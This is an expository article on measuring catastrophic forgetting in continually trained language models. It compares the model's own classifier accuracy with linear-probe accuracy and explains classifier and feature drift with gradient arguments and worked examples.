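# Linear probes and the model's own classifier as measures of what language models retain after continual learning

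## Two ways to score a task learned earlier

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Developers of language models use it to train an existing model on new text, new tasks or new human preferences, because the alternative is to repeat the original training on an updated body of text. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes that alternative as prohibitively expensive.

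The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting: a network that learns something new tends to lose, quickly and drastically, what it had learned before. The severity of this came as a surprise. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found otherwise: even a little training on new material did drastic damage. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget far less than this. A lack of room in the network is not the explanation, since the same network learns both tasks if the training mixes them. (Hence replay, the practice of mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into later training.)

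In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into vectors, to sort news articles into four topics and then to grade the sentiment of Amazon product reviews on a five-step scale. The simplest way to do this is sequential fine-tuning, which trains the model on each task in turn and takes no measure against forgetting. Afterwards, one can count how many news articles the model still sorts correctly. Early studies of forgetting relied mainly on this kind of count, according to the literature review in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). Later studies also examined the network's internal features.

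### Encoder, classifier and competing answers

A network for tasks like these has two parts. The encoder turns an input into a feature vector $z$, which in the base version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. The classifier, the model's own output layer, holds one class vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. It scores each class by the inner product $w_c \cdot z$ (some models add a constant, the bias) and predicts the class with the highest score.

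Training adjusts both parts together, but *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023), a study of image networks, recommends thinking of them as separate entities. Separating them is useful because the count of correct answers doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of an error. If the model gets an old news article wrong after its training on reviews, $z$ may no longer contain the topic, or it may still contain the topic in a form that no longer fits the class vectors.

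That count also depends on how many answers compete. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, sort test settings by whether the model receives the identity of the task along with the input. In the task-incremental setting it does, so for a news article only the four topic scores compete. In the class-incremental setting it does not, and all nine classes compete, topics and sentiment grades alike. (Their remaining setting, domain-incremental learning, keeps the same labels and changes the kind of input: restaurant reviews after product reviews, say.)

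In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) use two tests that differ only in which scores they compare. When BERT is the encoder, they add a new output layer for each task. The class-incremental test compares the scores from all the layers, while the task-incremental test compares only those from the layer for the input's task. A given network can never do better on the class-incremental test, because a class with the highest score overall also has the highest score within its task. But it can do worse. If a football report scores 1.1 for "sports", less for the other topics, and 2.5 for the top sentiment grade, the task-incremental test counts it as correct and the class-incremental test counts it as an error.

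Authors do not always use these names the same way. Tao and colleagues call their setting task-incremental, but their classifier covers the classes of all tasks at once, 33 in the full sequence of five datasets. Its score is therefore class-incremental by van de Ven and Tolias's definition.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a new linear classifier that an experimenter fits to the features of a frozen encoder. To probe the news task after the training on reviews:

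1. Save the model and freeze the encoder, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Put a new linear layer with fresh weights in place of the classifier. For four topics and 768 features that means 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights.
3. Train this layer, and nothing else, on labelled news articles.
4. Measure its accuracy on news articles that played no part in step 3.

In symbols, step 3 looks for

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \mathcal{L}\big(W f_\theta(X),\, Y\big),$$

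where $f_\theta$ is the frozen encoder, $X$ and $Y$ are the old task's training inputs and labels, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. This is essentially the formula of Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, who worked with image networks. The aim is to find out how well the best possible linear classifier would do with the encoder as it now stands. A fit to a finite training set only approximates that classifier, so the test score may fall somewhat short of the true optimum.

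In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) credit Murata, Toyota and Ohara with an earlier, slightly more general method, published in 2020. It retrains every layer above a chosen hidden layer on the old data, then compares the result with the original network's accuracy. If the chosen layer is the last one before the output, this is a linear probe. Tao and colleagues used a single linear layer for their text classification probes partly because a simple probe has less influence on the result, so the score depends more on the encoder.

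Papers fit the probe in different ways. Zheng and colleagues train the layer for 20 passes over the data and leave out the bias because they found that it makes no significant difference. Lanzillotta and colleagues, whose networks classify images, use logistic regression from a standard software library. The set of classes the probe chooses from matters more. Tao and colleagues fit a separate probe for each task, so their news probe chooses from only the four topics, while the model's own classifier chooses from every class in the sequence. Part of any difference between the two scores is therefore due to the probe's easier test.

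In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the mismatch can be reversed, with the probe covering more classes than the model's own classifier. They fit one probe to the mixed data of all tasks, including tasks the model has not yet been trained on. One of their datasets divides 150 kinds of user request into 15 tasks of ten. After four tasks, the classifier covers 40 classes, while the probe covers all 150. The two cover the same classes only after the last task. Hess and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring both the classifier and the probe on the classes of one task at a time. They point out that a test over all classes so far would get harder with every new task, which would make scores harder to compare over time.

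Whatever its design, the probe needs labelled data from the old task, which continual learning withholds from the model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their probes score well because they train on the data of all tasks, whereas the original classifier trains only on the current one. A high probe score therefore measures the encoder rather than the performance a user would get from the model as it stands.

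### Observed accuracy, probe accuracy and two kinds of forgetting

The usual bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task they test the model on every task in the sequence, and enter the results in a square table with one row for each stage of training and one column for each task tested. Let $A(i,j)$ be the observed accuracy, that is, the test accuracy on task $j$ of the model with its own classifier, just after training on task $i$. Let $A^{*}(i,j)$ be the probe accuracy on the same task at the same point. For a task $j$ and a later task $i$,

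$$\text{output forgetting} = A(j,j) - A(i,j),$$

$$\text{representation forgetting} = A^{*}(j,j) - A^{*}(i,j).$$

A positive number means a loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues call output forgetting "shallow" and representation forgetting "deep". Hess and colleagues use the term "feature forgetting" for representation forgetting.

Some papers reverse the sign. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average $A(T,j) - A(j,j)$ over all tasks before the last one, $T$, and call the result backward transfer, so forgetting comes out negative. Lanzillotta and colleagues subtract the earlier accuracy from the later in their main text, and the later from the earlier in their appendix. It is worth checking whether a higher number means more or less forgetting before comparing figures across papers.

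The probe gap is the difference between the two scores at a single moment, $A^{*}(i,j) - A(i,j)$. It does not measure forgetting, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of it. Suppose observed accuracy on news is 94% right after the news training and 10% after the reviews, while probe accuracy goes from 95% to 90%. Output forgetting is then 84 points and representation forgetting is 5. The probe gap grows from 1 point to 80, and this growth of 79 points equals output forgetting minus representation forgetting, which always holds by definition. But neither kind of forgetting can be calculated from the final gap alone. The gap could be 80 points whether probe accuracy had never changed or had dropped from 99% to 90%.

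The table also has entries for tasks the model has not yet trained on. When each task has its own output layer, observed accuracy on these tasks is no better than chance, because that layer is still untrained. A probe may already do well, because features learned from other training can help. For this reason, Hess and colleagues also express forgetting relative to what the model gained from learning the task.

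### Swapped features

The two scores can diverge completely, as a toy encoder with two features shows. Suppose the encoder outputs a pair of numbers $(a, b)$, and the classifier picks class 1 if $a$ is larger and class 2 otherwise. If $a$ is larger for every input of class 1 and $b$ is larger for every input of class 2, observed accuracy is 100%.

If later training swaps the two numbers while the classifier stays the same, an input of class 1 that used to produce $(3, 1)$ now produces $(1, 3)$, and the classifier picks class 2. It gets every other input wrong in the same way, so observed accuracy is 0%. A new probe learns the opposite rule, predicting class 1 if the second number is larger, and scores 100%. Output forgetting is 100 points and representation forgetting is zero.

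The general point is due to Davari and colleagues. They consider a network with one shared encoder and a separate classifier for each task, and note that reordering the features which feed those classifiers produces total forgetting by the standard measure, although the network has lost no knowledge about the data. The algebra is short. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders the features and $W$ is the old classifier, then

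$$W z = (W P^{-1})(P z),$$

so a linear layer with weights $W P^{-1}$ gives every input exactly the scores it had before. Nothing here requires $P$ to be a reordering. Any invertible matrix will do, including one that rotates or stretches the features.

Suppose the toy encoder's data are symmetric, so that each class 1 input has a class 2 counterpart with the two features swapped, such as $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. If later training breaks the encoder by replacing both features with their sum, both of these inputs produce $(4, 4)$, and no classifier can tell them apart.

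| What the encoder outputs | Observed accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$, right after training | 100% | 100% |
| $(b, a)$, features swapped | 0% | 100% |
| $(a+b,\ a+b)$, features merged | 50% | 50% |

Observed accuracy is lower after the swap than after the merger, even though the swap destroyed nothing and the merger destroyed everything that distinguished the classes.

Real encoders do not change this neatly, so a high probe score on a real model is harder to interpret. The features may have survived from the news training, or BERT may have already learned them from general text. Part of the score may also come from what the probe itself learned from a full training set of labelled articles. Even features that did survive may be in a form that the rest of the model does not use. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar measurements on image networks. Davari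 and colleagues report that representations often lose very little, while Hess and colleagues find that most of what a task added is soon lost.

The problem, then, is what one may infer about a model's knowledge of a task when observed accuracy and probe accuracy disagree. It remains a live one. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to look for what fine-tuning has left intact, and a study of image classifiers from the same year has the title *Lost or Hidden?* (2026)

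## How far apart the two scores lie

The best-known early measurement of both scores comes from image networks. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the tasks in sequence. Each task had its own output layer and the test was task-incremental, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

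Observed accuracy on the first task was 82.2% just after training on it. After the tenth task it was 20.8%, but a linear probe on the final encoder still scored 64.8% on the first task. Averaged over all ten tasks, final accuracy was 35.5% observed and 70.8% with probes.

Output forgetting on the first task is therefore 61 points. Representation forgetting is harder to determine because the published table doesn't include probe accuracy from just after the first task. A probe would probably have done about as well then as the newly trained classifier, which implies a loss of about 17 points. That is far less than 61, but still about a quarter of what the network had gained over guessing.

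In a smaller experiment, Davari and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks and trained a ResNet on one and then the other. They fitted probes before and after the training on the second task. Observed accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, and probe accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. Almost all of the drop in probe accuracy was at the top of the network. Probes on the two lowest blocks of layers scored about a point higher than before.

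They also tested a network that had first been trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Training it on bird species lowered its observed accuracy on ImageNet from 71.6% to 50.9%, while a probe reached 64.5%. The probe gaps in these experiments, all from sequential fine-tuning in the same paper, are 44, 16 and 14 points, so the gap has no typical size even among image networks.

### BERT on classification and question answering

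Tao and colleagues ran the comparison on BERT with their five text datasets: news articles, encyclopedia entries, questions from Yahoo, and reviews from Amazon and Yelp. Each has 115,000 training and 7,600 test examples. They trained BERT on the datasets in four orders without replay and then fitted the probes. Average probe accuracy for the four orders was 75.9%, 76.8%, 75.2% and 76.8%. A model trained on all five datasets together scored 78.9%.

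The observed accuracy comes from earlier work by d'Autume and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that BERT may get almost nothing right on the first task after such a sequence. The two scores therefore come from different training runs, and also from different tests, since the probes had fewer classes to choose from. The gap is clearly very large, but I would not put an exact figure on it.

The shortfall of two to four points from joint training is not a pure measure of forgetting either. *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small network for handwritten digits. The network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, then small digits from large ones on noisy images. A linear probe was then tested on telling odd from even on noisy images. The probe did better when it could use stored copies of the encoder from both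 stages, and that gain reflects forgetting. But it did better still on an encoder trained on both tasks together, although the stored copies cannot have forgotten anything. Training on all the data together evidently produces features that training on the tasks separately does not. If the same holds for BERT, part of the shortfall is knowledge that the model never had.

Tao and colleagues measured both scores in the same question-answering runs. In these tasks, the model marks where the answer to a question starts and ends in a passage. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit when the marked words overlap with the correct ones. They trained BERT on four such tasks in sequence, for 15,000 steps each, and fitted new probes every 1,250 steps. On earlier tasks, the probes stayed well above the model's own output layer, and their scores dropped only a little after training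 moved on to later tasks.

On the four question-answering tasks, the observed scores fell but never reached zero. These tasks all use the same output layer because each requires predicting where an answer starts and ends, so training on a new task keeps that layer partly usable for the old ones. The classification tasks have separate class vectors. A near-zero observed score is therefore partly due to the output layer's design.

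### Pythia and GPT-2

Zheng and colleagues extended the comparison to models that generate text. They used GPT-2 and five Pythia models, which were built for research and have up to 1.4 billion parameters. On CLINC150, a dataset of 150 kinds of user request split into 15 tasks, average observed accuracy on the tasks learned so far fell from about 98% to about 10%. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, probe accuracy was 91.1% after the last task, almost exactly what it had been before the first. Both scores cover the same classes by then, so the gap of roughly 80 points can't be explained by the probe having an easier test.

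FewRel, a dataset of 80 kinds of relation between two things named in a sentence, gave a similar result over eight tasks. Final observed accuracy was 13.4%, and final probe accuracy was 77.4%. Probe accuracy had been 52.2% before the first task, so the training that left observed accuracy so low also made the encoder more useful for classifying these relations.

The table lists final scores after sequential fine-tuning, averaged over all tasks. The image network is from Davari and colleagues, and the language models are from Zheng and colleagues. OntoNotes5 and I2B2 test how well a model finds names and similar items in text, and their scores are F1 averaged over classes. The GPT-2 runs used a cosine classifier, which scores each class by the angle between its vector and the features, ignoring their lengths.

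| Model | Data | Tasks | Observed | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 35.5 | 70.8 |
| BERT-base | OntoNotes5 | 6 | 4.4 | 71.9 |
| BERT-base | I2B2 | 5 | 5.3 | 73.4 |
| Pythia-410m | CLINC150 | 15 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| Pythia-410m | FewRel | 8 | 13.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-2 base | CLINC150 | 15 | 1.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-2 large | CLINC150 | 15 | 6.5 | 93.9 |

(For Pythia-410m on CLINC150, Zheng and colleagues give 9.3% in one table and 12.3% in another for what looks like the same run. Nothing here depends on the difference.)

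Most of the observed scores for Pythia are close to what a model would get if it got the newest task right and everything else wrong. With $T$ tasks, that average accuracy is $1/T$. For the eight tasks of FewRel it is 12.5%, and the observed score was 13.4%. Zheng and colleagues also report 12.6% on another dataset with eight tasks, 14.9% on one with seven (where $1/T$ is 14.3%) and 19.7% on one with five (20%). They confirm that accuracy on old tasks drops to nearly zero while accuracy on the new task stays high. So an average of 10% after 15 tasks does not indicate worse forgetting than 20% after five, because in both cases the model can perform only the latest task.

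*Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* (Wu, Caccia and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern in BERT, GPT-2 and three other language models of that period. In one of its class-incremental tests, the models learned 163 kinds of event, about ten at a time. Sequential fine-tuning left all five models between 6% and 8%, close to $1/T$, which is about 6%.

They also ran a task-incremental test, in which the model is told which task each request belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. On CLINC150, this raised BERT's score from 15.1% to 51.2%, GPT-2's from 9.8% to 32.1%, and that of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 6.0% to 15.2%. With joint training, all three scored about 97% on this test. Competition from other tasks' classes therefore accounts for a good part of BERT's errors, but BERT still gets about half the requests wrong without it.

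The more recent *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly, while the model's internal representations drift slowly. The experiments use sequences generated by a formal grammar, and the fine-tuning data omit some of its rules. The linear probe's test is harder than in the older studies because the probe is trained only on rules that fine-tuning kept and tested on the deleted ones. It can do well only if the model still represents both kinds of rule in the same way.

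### Method rankings depend on the score

The choice of score also changes how much better one training method looks than another. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Davari and colleagues compared sequential fine-tuning with replay of 20 stored images per class. Replay's advantage on the first task was about 40 points in observed accuracy (61.3% against 20.8%) but only 11 points in probe accuracy (76.0% against 64.8%). The advantage also shrinks for Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises the network when its outputs for old tasks change. When the ImageNet network learned to classify birds, this method preserved 12.7 points more observed accuracy than plain fine-tuning, but only 2.7 points more probe accuracy.

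Zheng and colleagues' results for Pythia-410m are more extreme:

| Method | CLINC150 observed | CLINC150 probe | FewRel observed | FewRel probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 9.3 | 91.1 | 13.4 | 77.4 |
| L2KD | 22.5 | 90.9 | 37.1 | 76.6 |
| LAMOL | 43.4 | 91.3 | 28.4 | 81.5 |
| SEQ* | 84.5 | 91.1 | 62.0 | 77.5 |

LAMOL has the model generate its own practice examples of old tasks, and L2KD also trains the model to imitate a teacher model. SEQ*, which Zheng and colleagues designed, freezes the encoder after the first task. On CLINC150 the observed scores span 75 points, while the probe scores span less than half a point, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

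On FewRel, SEQ* beats LAMOL by 34 points in observed accuracy but trails it by 4 points in probe accuracy, and even the 4-point gap is several times the variation between runs. SEQ* is therefore the better choice for using the model as it stands, but LAMOL is slightly better for someone who plans to fit a new classifier anyway. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most continual learning methods add no new knowledge to the encoder. The CLINC150 results fit that conclusion well, but LAMOL's 4-point lead in probe accuracy on FewRel suggests that it did add some.

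A probe score needs a full set of labelled data, but a few labelled images per class can close a good deal of the gap between the two scores. Davari and colleagues trained an image network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together and needs no classifier. After the last of the ten tasks, they averaged the features of five labelled images per class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This method scored 48.0% on the first task, well short of the 70.4% that a linear probe scored on the same kind of network.

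### Larger networks

In the same CIFAR-100 experiment, making the network four times as wide raised the final observed accuracy on the first task only from 20.8% to 21.2%, but raised probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%. Ramasesh and colleagues had looked only at observed accuracy and concluded that larger networks resist forgetting only if they are pre-trained. Davari and colleagues conclude from the probes that larger networks forget less even when trained from scratch.

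With online training, where the data arrive as a stream, the wider network had a lower average observed accuracy (19.8% against 22.3%) but a higher average probe accuracy (41.7% against 36.4%). Increasing the depth from 18 layers to 101 lowered both.

The width result is uncertain for two reasons. A network four times as wide also gives the probe four times as many features, which could raise its score even if forgetting were the same. The online figures are also erratic. On the narrow network, plain fine-tuning scored 4 points higher than replay of five images per class in probe accuracy on the first task, but on the wide network it scored 12 points lower. The published figures have no error estimates.

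Tao and colleagues compared each final probe score with the score of a model fine-tuned on that dataset alone, and found that larger language models came somewhat closer to it. BERT-tiny, the smallest version, fell short by 8 to 10 points on average, depending on the order of the tasks, BERT-base by 2 to 4, and BERT-large by 1 to 4. Most of the improvement is therefore between the tiny and base versions. The gap for BERT-large is also slightly understated, because its comparison score on the Yahoo questions was unusually low, and the probe beat that score in two of the task orders.

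*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more domain knowledge and reasoning, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is compatible with the probe results, because an exam score is a form of observed accuracy and does not measure what happened to the features. Still, the mild losses in BERT and Pythia may not carry over to models hundreds of times their size.

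### When the probe falls too

The clearest case of a steep fall in both scores again comes from image networks. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five further groups of 100. After each stage, they fitted a probe for all 1,000 classes on the full training set. Under plain fine-tuning, probe accuracy fell significantly after the first added group and never returned to its starting level, even though their version of fine-tuning replayed 20 stored images per old class. Accuracy on each group of classes peaked just after training on that group and then dropped.

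Five of the other methods they tested kept a nearly flat score throughout, while the score of a network trained on all the classes so far rose with every group. The five methods had prevented forgetting largely by keeping the encoder from learning anything new, and their final encoders were hardly better than the ones they started with. A method can therefore keep a steady probe score over all classes, old and new, even though its encoder has failed to learn.

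Kim and Han found severe representation forgetting where Davari and colleagues found it mild, likely because their probe had a harder task. Fairly crude features are enough to tell ten classes apart, but telling 1,000 apart requires fine distinctions, which later training can destroy first. Their encoder had also learned 500 classes at the start, so it held more learned information that later training could destroy.

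BERT's results also depend on the difficulty of the task. In one of the orders that Tao and colleagues tested, BERT-base learned to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds, then Yahoo questions into ten topics, then news and reviews. At the end, the probe for encyclopedia entries scored 99.0%, against 99.3% for a model trained on them alone. The probe for Yahoo questions scored 64.4%, against 75.1%, a loss of nearly 11 points that doesn't show in the average over five datasets. Of two other models of about the same size, GPT-2 lost only 4 points on the Yahoo questions and ELECTRA lost 15. The models therefore differ a lot, at least on this dataset, whether because of architecture or pre-training, although Tao and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture don't obviously affect retention.

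Zheng and colleagues found that BERT's probe accuracy fell significantly when the model was trained with a cosine classifier, but not with an ordinary linear one. In the name-finding tests, the probe scored 1 to 3 points lower after sequential fine-tuning than after methods that protect the encoder, which they attribute to forgetting in the encoder.

Wu and colleagues examined BERT layer by layer and found forgetting in the middle and last layers, with an obvious drop under sequential fine-tuning compared with replay or joint training. Later papers draw different conclusions from the study. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* cites it for the damage to those layers, while Zheng and colleagues add that BERT's features remained good at the last step and that the failure was in the classifier.

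Some of the disagreement may come from the method of measurement. Wu and colleagues averaged the features of each class in the test set and assigned every test example to the nearest average, instead of fitting linear classifiers. When Zheng and colleagues tried a similar method, using averages from the training data, it scored far below a linear probe on every model. A drop in such a score may mean that the classes have become less compact, even if a linear probe could still separate them.

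All of these probes test the tasks in the training sequence. *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023) instead used probes on all 12 layers of BERT to test general knowledge of language, such as the tense of a sentence or the depth of its grammatical structure. Some scores rose above those of the original BERT during the sequence, but fell below them after training on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Continual learning can thus damage knowledge that no task in the sequence measures, and a probe fitted to an old task might not detect the loss.

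## Why the classifier fails while the features still separate the classes

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, can open a large probe gap even if the encoder never changes. For a training example with features $z$ and correct class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z}},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The gradient for the class vector $w_c$ is

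$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = \big(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\big)\, z,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training moves each class vector against its gradient. The correct class's vector therefore moves towards $z$, and every other class vector moves away from $z$, in proportion to the probability of its class.

While the model trains on a task, each of the task's class vectors is pushed toward the features of its own class and away from those of other classes. Once the model moves on to a new task, no training example belongs to an old class, so the old class vectors are only pushed away from the new features. This push fades only when the model gives the old classes almost no probability on new inputs.

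This would be harmless if old and new inputs had unrelated features. One training step of size $\eta$ on a new input changes an old class's score on an old input by

$$\Delta(w_{\text{old}} \cdot z_{\text{old}}) = -\eta\, p_{\text{old}}\,(z_{\text{new}} \cdot z_{\text{old}}),$$

which is zero if the two feature vectors are at right angles. In language models they are usually nowhere near it. Zheng and colleagues measured the angles between the features that BERT and Pythia produce for CLINC150 before any fine-tuning, and found that the features all lie in a narrow cone around a shared direction. The inner product $z_{\text{new}} \cdot z_{\text{old}}$ is then large and positive, so a push away from new features also lowers the old classes' scores on old inputs.

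The class vectors of their linear probes, by contrast, were almost at right angles to the features, so the probes hardly use the shared direction and tell classes apart by the smaller differences around it. This is expected when all classes are fitted together, because each class vector is pushed along the shared direction by its own examples and against it by all the others, and these pushes largely cancel, which does not happen in sequential fine-tuning.

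### A worked example

In a simple example, a frozen encoder outputs $z_{\text{old}} = (1, 0.5)$ for an old input and $z_{\text{new}} = (1, 1)$ for a new one, about 18 degrees apart. The class vectors start at $w_{\text{old}} = (2, 0)$ and $w_{\text{new}} = (0, 0)$. Both inputs score 2 for the old class and 0 for the new one, so the model gives the old class a probability of 0.88 in both cases and classifies only the old input correctly.

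One step of size 1 on the new input subtracts $0.88 \times (1, 1)$ from the old class vector and adds the same amount to the new one:

$$w_{\text{old}} = (1.12, -0.88), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = (0.88, 0.88).$$

The model now classifies the new input correctly, with scores of 0.24 for the old class and 1.76 for the new one. But it misclassifies the old input, which scores 0.68 for its own class and 1.32 for the new one. The features have not changed, and a linear probe would still find a line that separates the two inputs, such as the line through the origin with normal $(0.75, -1)$, which gives a value of 0.25 for the old input and −0.25 for the new one.

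Small steps give the same result as the unrealistically large step of size 1. By the time the new class has a probability of about two thirds on the new input, the old input is already misclassified. When training alternates between the two inputs, the classifier gets both right after the third round, so it fails here because the old input is missing from the training data.

### Classifier drift in BERT and Pythia

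Liu and Huang (2023) tested this effect in isolation in *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, where they call it classifier drift. They froze a pre-trained BERT and trained only the output layer to classify events mentioned in text, introducing the event types in five successive groups. F1 on the types learned so far fell from 90.1 after the first group to 22.3 after the last. Training the output layer on all five groups together, with the same frozen features, gave 76.0. The 54-point difference therefore comes entirely from training the classifier one group at a time. The two scores were 12.5 and 73.5 for named entities, and 14.3 and 73.3 for relations.

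They also tracked the scores on test examples from the first group of events. The correct class's score fell a little and then levelled off, while the highest score among the newest classes rose with every group. The old score levels off because the gradient on an old class vector shrinks with that class's probability, which soon approaches zero. The newest scores keep rising because each new group has to outscore the previous one, whose vectors already point along the shared direction. Freezing the old class vectors is therefore not enough by itself, and when Liu and Huang did so, the final F1 was only 26.8. In the worked example, fixing $w_{\text{old}}$ at $(2, 0)$ delays the error until the second step.

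Zheng and colleagues found that after sequential fine-tuning, the new class vectors were no longer than the old ones, and in BERT-large they were shorter. So although a longer vector gives larger scores at the same angle, length doesn't explain why the new classes score higher. A cosine classifier, which ignores length, didn't help either. Pythia-410m reached only 6.0% observed accuracy on CLINC150 with one, against 9.3% with an ordinary classifier. In the worked example, the new class vector is also shorter than the old one after the step (1.25 against 1.42), but it scores higher because it lies 18 degrees from the old input, while the old vector lies 65 degrees from it.

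That leaves the angles. To track them, Zheng and colleagues defined a "moving distance". After training on task $i$, they compute the cosine between each of that task's class vectors and the average feature vector, or centre, of every class in every task. After $k$ more tasks they compute the cosines again, and take the average absolute change:

$$\mathrm{MD}^{\,i}_{\,i+k} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big|\,C^{\,i}_{\,i+k}[m,n] - C^{\,i}_{\,i}[m,n]\,\Big|.$$

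$C[m,n]$ is the cosine between class centre $m$ and class vector $n$, $M$ is the total number of classes across all tasks, and $N$ is the number of classes in task $i$. In the worked example, the old class vector's cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.43 with the old input and from 0.71 to 0.12 with the new input, so its moving distance is 0.53.

In Pythia-410m and BERT-large, the classifier's vectors for old classes moved a long way by this measure, while those of new probes fitted at each stage hardly moved. The best position for an old class's vector relative to the features therefore stayed about the same, but the classifier's vectors moved away from it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the forgetting occurs in the classifier, not the encoder.

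### Confusion between tasks and within a task

The gradient also predicts which mistakes to expect. Consider two classes $a$ and $b$ from the same old task. A step on a new input changes the difference between their scores on an old input by

$$-\eta\,(p_a - p_b)\,(z_{\text{new}} \cdot z_{\text{old}}).$$

If the model gives two old classes about the same probability on a new input, training on that input lowers both scores by about the same amount. The model then picks new classes over the old ones but still ranks the old ones in the same order. If new inputs resemble one old class much more than another, that class's score falls further, and the model confuses the two even when it is told which task the input belongs to. This may partly explain why BERT still got about half of the CLINC150 requests wrong in the task-incremental test.

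Tao and colleagues drew a similar distinction by examining the features. They call a loss of order among the classes of one task "intra-task forgetting" and a loss of the boundary between tasks "inter-task forgetting". After sequential fine-tuning, the areas of different tasks overlapped in two-dimensional maps of BERT's features.

They studied the order within a task by enclosing the features of each class in a covering cone. The cone has its tip at the origin and contains every vector $x$ that satisfies

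$$\frac{x \cdot c}{\|x\|\,\|c\|} \ge \delta,$$

where $c$ is the central axis and a larger $\delta$ makes the cone narrower. The algorithm looks for the narrowest cone that still contains at least 95% of the class's training examples, discarding outliers in rounds because some labels are wrong.

Tao and colleagues then trained BERT on news articles, followed by 30,000 Amazon reviews without replay. Before the reviews, they recorded each article's nearest neighbours within its class. Afterwards, they measured how close each article and its former neighbours lay to the axis of the class's new cone, and correlated the two measurements across each class. The correlation was near 0.5 for one class and between 0.72 and 0.84 for the other three, and it changed little as the number of neighbours varied from 5 to 100. They infer that the features turn in an orderly way, so that articles close together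 before the reviews remain close afterwards.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares distances from the axis, and two articles on opposite sides of a cone can be equally far from its axis. It is also computed within each class separately, so it can't show that the four topics stayed apart. The news probe's high score is better evidence that they did.

The cones of different tasks can overlap, and their areas can run together on a two-dimensional map, while a linear boundary in hundreds of dimensions still divides the classes. Tao and colleagues' probes don't test this across tasks, because they never have to tell a news article from a review. Zheng and colleagues' Pythia probe covers all tasks at once, and its 91% on CLINC150 would be impossible if the features of different tasks had merged.

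### Features that drift away from the classifier

So far the class vectors have done the moving. Tao and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the features of old inputs turn into the region of the new task and the classifier assigns them to it. Cross-entropy produces this feature drift as well, because it also has a gradient for the features:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\big)\, w_c.$$

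Training moves the features of a new input towards the correct class vector and away from the old class vectors that the model scores too highly. Any encoder update that does this also moves the features of every other input that has a similar representation at the layer below.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked this out for a two-layer network that stores facts. If the inputs to its first layer share a component of strength $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, then to a first approximation the features of all old facts move together:

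$$\dot{z}_{\text{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient above over the new facts. The common shift is largest when the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary. If they are spread over all of it, their gradients mostly cancel.

The worked example can also show this if the class vectors stay at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ and the features move instead. A step of size 1 shifts the new input by $(-1.76, 0)$. If the old input shifts by the same amount, it lands at $(-0.76, 0.5)$, and its score for the old class drops from 2 to −1.52.

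| State | Old input, old class | Old input, new class | Normal of a separating line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2.00 | 0.00 | (0.75, −1) |
| Class vectors move | 0.68 | 1.32 | (0.75, −1) |
| Features move | −1.52 | 0.00 | (−1, −1) |

Observed accuracy on the old input falls to zero either way, and probe accuracy stays at 100%.

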